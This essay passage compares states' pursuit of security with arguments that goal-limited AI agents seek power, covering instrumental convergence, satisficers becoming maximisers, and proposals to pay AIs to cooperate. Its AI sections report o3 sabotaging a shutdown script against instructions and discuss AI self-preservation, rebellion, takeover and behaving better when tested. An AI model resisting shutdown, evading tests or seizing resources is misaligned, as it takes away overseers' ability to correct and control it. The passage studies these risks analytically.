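A state with a security threshold can still want more and more power if it keeps recognising new dangers. In the earlier model, a 95 per cent chance of surviving one danger took about 30 units of power. Suppose the state recognises ten separate dangers, each of which could destroy it, and still wants a 95 per cent chance of surviving them all. It must cut the chance of being destroyed by each one to about one in 195, which takes 53 units per danger. If no measure protects against more than one danger, the state needs about 530 units in total, almost eighteen times as many as before.

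The state has not become greedier or more timid, and it would still stop if the list stopped growing. Baldwin advises specifying which values a policy protects, and from what. This would not shorten the list by itself, but it would at least help a government see that its goal had changed.

Such a state may gain power over its own citizens and companies rather than gain territory. Tariffs, export controls and the screening of foreign investment all give a government more of this power, which territorial measures of expansion would miss.

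### Motives and real dangers

The wider use of the word "security" is weak evidence about what governments want. Securitization theory describes how speakers use the word and leaves open whether they believe what they say. A steel company that asks for a tariff presumably wants higher prices, and it talks about security because that argument helps its case under the law. Around 2000, American officials began to describe HIV/AIDS as a security issue on the grounds that it could topple African governments. Drezner thinks they may have exaggerated, but the argument helped win funding for a programme credited with saving millions of lives. Neither case shows a growing desire for safety. But the budgets and legal powers that follow when officials make such claims are real, whatever the motive.

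Another difficulty is knowing whether the audience accepted the security claim. Researchers need to know this under a definition by Buzan and Wæver, cited in Stritzel (2007), in which securitization is a *successful* speech act. Inferring acceptance from the fact that the measures went ahead makes the theory impossible to refute. Other tests, such as a legislative vote, can give the opposite answer. In April 2025 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada, but the tariffs stayed.

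McDonald argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the theory is too narrow because it focuses on powerful speakers, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats. The metal tariffs support this criticism, because after 2018 they spread mainly through request forms and lists of product codes, with very little speech for anyone to accept or reject.

Some of the widening also follows real changes in the world. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, more than any war has. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and missiles, and some Western car factories had to stop work because they lacked magnets. A list of security threats that left out pandemics and critical minerals would be less accurate. Think Global Health notes that Drezner's examples of overstretch include both pandemics and climate change, which are probably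 the hardest cases for his argument.

Wæver's warning applies even to real dangers, because calling a disease a security threat does not make secrecy and emergency powers a good way to fight it. But governments often neglect problems that are not called security threats, and he said less about how work on those problems would be funded through ordinary politics.

### When the claim fails

Governments sometimes reject security claims, and not always the weakest ones. In 2001 the Commerce Department investigated imports of iron ore and semi-finished steel and found no threat to national security. In 2019 it found that imports of uranium, which is used in nuclear weapons, did pose a threat. Although Trump later protected kitchen cabinets on security grounds, he disagreed with the uranium finding and declined to restrict imports, probably because American power stations depended on foreign supplies.

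Other countries can also refuse to accept a security claim. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Its trading partners were openly sceptical, and it dropped the limits on leather and plastic shoes less than two years later.

Wæver's most important example is Eastern Europe. For decades communist leaders could call a protest a threat to the state and crush it, with Soviet tanks if necessary. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled police and soldiers, but no leader in Berlin would give a clear order to use them, and local officials let the march go ahead. Wæver thought the regimes fell when their elites lost confidence and nobody wanted to call for order. Four months earlier China's leaders had faced a similar challenge in Beijing and had been willing to use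 troops to suppress it.

He gave some of the credit to earlier West German policy. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in 1969, accepted the existing borders in Eastern Europe, which took away one of the communist governments' best excuses for treating every contact with the West as an attack. The policy resembles Wolfers's advice to remove an opponent's reasons for hostility, but Brandt also wanted to change what the opponent could plausibly call a threat.

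An issue that is no longer treated as a security matter can become one again. Russia disappeared from American strategies after the Cold War and returned once Putin's government had become threatening. The United States ended its emergency over Burma in 2016 and declared a new one after the army seized power there in 2021.

Even so, some fears have disappeared for generations without either side becoming strong enough to rule out an attack. Wæver observed that people who are completely secure do not call their condition security, because the question never comes up. In the 1920s a Canadian officer drew up a plan to invade the United States before it could invade Canada, and in 1930 American officers approved a plan for war with the British Empire that included seizing Canadian ports. Both armies had abandoned their plans by 1939. Canada never became able to defend itself against its neighbour,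 but Canadians stopped thinking of the United States as a possible enemy until Trump began saying that Canada should become the fifty-first state.

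## Does an AI with a limited goal still have reason to acquire resources?

A state that keeps recognising new dangers can want more and more power without becoming greedier. Philosophers and AI researchers have made a similar argument about AI agents, and have worked out parts of it more exactly than anyone has for states. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to achieve a goal. Even if that goal is only to make 32 paperclips, the agent may have a reason to gather as many resources as it can.

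### Different goals, the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain means help with almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed these means as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi need not care about its own existence, but it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off.

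Survival is a less basic goal for Bostrom's agents than for Mearsheimer's great powers. If a program can make an exact copy that pursues the same goal, deleting the original does little to hinder that goal, so Bostrom thought preserving the goal could matter more to the program than preserving itself.

Bostrom thought that an AI without rivals might still have reason to acquire resources after it had enough computers to run itself. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build ever stronger defences around it and computers to work out better ways of running it. Each addition might help very little. But once the AI had built one space probe that could copy itself, further expansion would take almost no effort, so by Gilpin's rule even a tiny benefit would justify it.

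Bostrom also described agents that might stop acquiring resources, either because they lack the technology to gather more easily or because they face competitors about as powerful as themselves. He admitted that nobody fully understands what a powerful agent would do if it were unsure whether others like it existed. His argument for unlimited acquisition applies to an agent that can expand with almost no effort, which no state has ever been able to do.

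### Three ways to stay unsatisfied

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. A page on the book's website, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, answers "Probably not" and gives three reasons.

An AI with a limited goal may have other goals too, and if even one of them has no limit, the AI still has reason to acquire more resources. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people on land have enough oxygen and don't stockpile it. Many of the same people would keep accepting extra wealth as long as it came easily, so they are insatiable overall. Similarly, Russia's leaders might have been content with a quiet frontier in Central Asia if they had not also cared about prestige.

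This reason works only if none of the agent's other goals gives it a reason not to take more. A person who would always like more money may also want to avoid robbing anyone, which limits how they try to get it.

The second reason is doubt, since an AI that can never be certain it has achieved its goal can keep spending resources to make success slightly more likely. Such an AI most closely resembles Hobbes's man of moderate tastes and Kissinger's revolutionary power.

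The third reason is that the AI may have something to guard for ever. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI whose only aim is to paint a particular car red. It could make extra sure that the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. A state that insists on surviving for ever is in much the same position, though its endless growth in the earlier model became extremely slow. The car example does not establish how fast the defences must grow. Bostrom's probes, which would take few resources to build, would make the expansion fast.

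Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with limited wants could still be a disaster for people. It might want only one solar system and take ours, or it might fear that humans would build a rival to it. Similarly, a state that would be content after one more conquest is still a threat to the neighbour it means to conquer.

### What counts as enough?

People describe several different agents as having a limited goal. Suppose three agents each have to make 32 paperclips.

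An AI that values each of the first 32 paperclips but gets nothing from any more has a bounded utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how good the agent finds it, and here that number has a maximum. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Another AI's only goal is for at least 32 paperclips to exist, and it maximizes the probability that they do. Its utility is also bounded, since success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

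The last is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it considers good enough. It might accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

Suppose that after one count the chance that a paperclip is missing or defective is one in 1,000, and that each recount divides this chance by ten. The satisficer stops after the first count. The agent that maximises the probability of success will recount for ever if recounting doesn't reduce anything else it values. So will the agent with the capped value, because its expected utility is always slightly below the maximum. Bostrom gave the paperclip example to show that even such an agent might keep acquiring resources to run more tests.

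The probability maximiser eventually stops recounting if each recount slightly reduces its utility. If success is worth 1,000 and each recount subtracts 0.01, the first recount is worth 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third only 0.009, so the agent stops after two. If each recount subtracts a tenth as much, the agent does only one more. It therefore has a fairly stable cost limit, like the state that weighed survival against expense.

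The satisficer seems the safest of the three. It does not look for more, but unlike a satiated state, it may accept a plan that happens to bring a great deal more, because that plan is also good enough.

### Would a satisficer stay modest?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, warned that an AI with a limited goal might turn itself into a maximiser, which seeks as much expected utility as it can get. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips is enough. If it can also rewrite its own program, one easy way to reach its target is to become a maximiser with the same utility function, since that maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers rule this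 out, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

A reader of his post gave an example. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it refuses them. The satisficer knows it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect 9, so the satisficer has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser before the toss.

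But a satisficer that can choose a whole plan in advance could plan to refuse the nine, without needing to rewrite itself. An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips would not gain from rewriting itself either, because it values nine and ten equally. Armstrong agreed, but replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which brings back the endless recounting. A satisficer that has already reached its target also has no reason to change. His argument shows that becoming a maximiser is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would choose it.

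Another commenter thought the more likely danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper and leave it running. Similarly, ministers in London were often content with a colonial frontier when the governor they had sent there wanted to expand it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, gave a different reason for concern. Suppose a robot can take a cherry now, or go to a table where it can choose between an apple and a banana. Two of the three fruits are good enough for it, and it picks at random between those two. If they are the apple and the banana, it always goes to the table. If one of them is the cherry, it goes half the time. Averaged over the three possible pairs, it goes to the table two times in three, because the table offers more options. If the table held 1,000 fruits, the robot would go there almost every time. Staying switched on and holding resources are like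 going to the table, because they leave an AI more outcomes to choose from.

Turner's result covers satisficers, maximisers and every other agent that judges plans only by their expected utility. It describes what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's goals, but developers don't choose goals that way. It also reveals little about a satisficer that breaks ties by choosing the plan that uses the fewest resources or causes the least disruption. Turner thought that systems trained to imitate people were much less likely to seek power in this way.

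### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the usual argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, if an AI only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it has a reason not to hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

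Gallow then asked what one could predict about a superintelligence whose desires were picked at random. One could predict nothing about a single choice between two actions, since its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With more options, or a series of choices, he found that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose actions that give it more choices later.

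The last of these is close to Turner's result. Suppose someone offers the AI ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first only one time in ten.

But an AI biased towards keeping its choices open may risk its own survival to do so. Gallow describes a game in which the AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias makes the AI more likely to choose roulette. He adds that a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other decision-makers tend to force more decisions on it. He concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

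In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends more of Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and the probabilities it could give them. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that allows more, and may even accept some risk to reach it.

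Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, for example, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first position, because it can rule out the fourth instead of running a one-in-six risk of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third.

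A state that wants only to be left alone is like an agent that wants only to avoid one outcome. It can accept many futures as long as nobody conquers it, so it mostly needs the power to prevent things, whereas a would-be conqueror mostly needs the power to bring about one particular future. Strong frontier forts suit such a state better than the large mobile army a conqueror needs, and nobody can say whether the forts or the army give more power without knowing what each is for.

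This difficulty disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and being very close to it is nearly as good. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less about an AI among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life.

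### How much power would an AI seek?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

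Thorstad argues that Turner's theorems do not establish the strongest claim. The theorems rely on counting the options that remain open to an agent, and an agent that is switched off has only one. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things such as count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. Either this is right, and designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, in which case counting options is not a good guide to its behaviour.

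He also doubts that a trained AI could easily have ended up with its values rearranged. By comparison, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't mere luck that he doesn't prefer the reverse.

Thorstad is right that the theorems leave a large gap, but closing it does not require showing that most AIs would seek world domination. As Tarsney points out, a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

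Thorstad bases part of his case on how language models respond. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because this would cause unnecessary harm. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has tools and a task to finish.

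A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, came closer to testing behaviour. Its researchers gave several models a short list of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program even though the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told o3 explicitly that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped.

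The model had a small, bounded task and sometimes removed an obstacle to completing it, as Bostrom would predict. The effect of clearer instructions suggests that it did so more because it took the task too literally than because it was trying to survive. The experiment did not measure hoarding. Measuring it would require offering an agent more money, computing power or access than its job required and recording how much it took.

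### Paying an AI to cooperate

If an AI with unwanted goals would rebel because it has little to lose, people could try giving it something to lose. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, and then paying them to cooperate. One utility function they use as an example is

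u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. The curve has the same shape as the survival curve in the earlier model of states. An AI with $100 has a utility of about 0.63, one with $394 has about 0.98, and one that owns the universe has practically 1.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and would leave it with nothing if it failed. The rebellion's expected utility is then about 0.5. The AI also thinks people are only 51 per cent likely to keep their promise to pay it. A promised payment of *x* dollars is therefore worth 0.51 × u(x), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98 per cent of what the rebellion could win.

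If the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability *p* and expects to be paid with probability *q*, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(*q*/(*q* − *p*)) dollars. No payment is large enough unless *q* is larger than *p*.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

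The $394 is the present value of all future payments, and Thornley and MacAskill calculate that it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. They suggest paying far more, in case people misjudge how cautious the AI is. Even if the AI were 10,000 times less averse to risk, a wage of about $1,000 a day would be enough. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 that it was almost sure of getting and give up a larger but less certain wage.

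This AI is never satiated and would always accept another dollar. It cooperates because rebelling would put its wage at risk. Like most states that have stopped expanding, it holds back because it would lose more than it gained by going further.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes something closer to real satiation. Training may leave an AI with an unintended desire that is easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores on its work. The paper proposes that developers give the AI nearly all of what it wants, as long as nobody catches it undermining them and the policy does not make it much less useful or more ambitious. An AI assured of its score might then put more effort into safety research that humans find hard to check, much as people who have eaten no longer need to lie or steal for food and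 can think about other things.

Redwood Research warns that satisfying an AI's modest desires could backfire, just as feeding a population that hates its government gives it more energy to organise a revolt. If nine tenths of an AI's motivation comes from desires that take little to satisfy and one tenth from a wish for power, satisfying the modest desires could leave the wish for power as the main driver of its behaviour. The modest desires would still make the AI reluctant to get caught, so it would be more cautious than an AI that wanted only power.

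Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. The Redwood post describes an informal trial in which Claude 4.6 Opus, an Anthropic model, could choose its reward. In one attempt it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Two attempts cannot show whether the model lacked preferences about rewards or had learned that people would disapprove of them.

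### When payment stops working

Both proposals fail against an AI that is nearly certain it can win. Under Redwood's plan, a typical satisfied AI would get 99 per cent of the most it could gain from desires that take few resources to satisfy. If it were 95 per cent sure that developers would keep their word, it would prefer to rebel once it put its chance of success above about 94 per cent. Under Thornley and MacAskill's plan, no wage is enough once the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promises. Tarsney expects agents with almost any goal to want power when they are this confident of winning. Payment therefore works best while AIs still have good reason to fear that rebellion would fail.

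Some critics object that paying risk-averse AIs may only delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill think the delay could be valuable, because people could pay weaker AIs to reveal their real goals and to help make later ones trustworthy. But the AIs would have to believe the offers, and they may doubt them because developers control almost everything an AI sees. Thornley and MacAskill recommend public commitments and a long record of paying.

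They also acknowledge that an AI might pretend to be cautious during training, or be cautious with small sums but reckless when it could take over the world. In their early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. No experiment can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so these results cannot settle what it would do with one.

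### Are states a good comparison?

A state or an AI agent with a limited aim can always have a use for more resources if it keeps doubting that the aim is safe and more resources are easy to acquire. Making resources harder to acquire, or giving the state or agent something valuable to lose, can stop it from expanding.

The comparison with states is weaker when it comes to who bears the burden of extra security. Wolfers's states have to tax reluctant citizens, whereas an AI running one more check has no taxpayers and bears a burden only if the check uses up something else it values. Conquerors also have to govern people who resist them, a difficulty an AI might not face if it needed land, energy and metal more than obedient subjects.

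Rivals may also have less time to respond to an AI than to an expanding state. Qin's neighbours had generations to unite against it, but an AI that could copy itself and improve its own abilities might gain a decisive lead much faster. However, it would start from a weaker position than most states, because people can inspect its work, restrict its access and switch it off.

People can also influence an AI's goals far more directly than a foreign government's. Developers can train an AI to accept a small reward, test it thousands of times and change it if it tries to get more, although a capable AI might notice the tests and behave better in them. They can also give it a task with an end. An AI that wants only to deliver the milk, and does not care what happens afterwards, has nothing left to protect once the milk has arrived. Governments rarely have goals like that, because they will still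 want their territory and independence next year.
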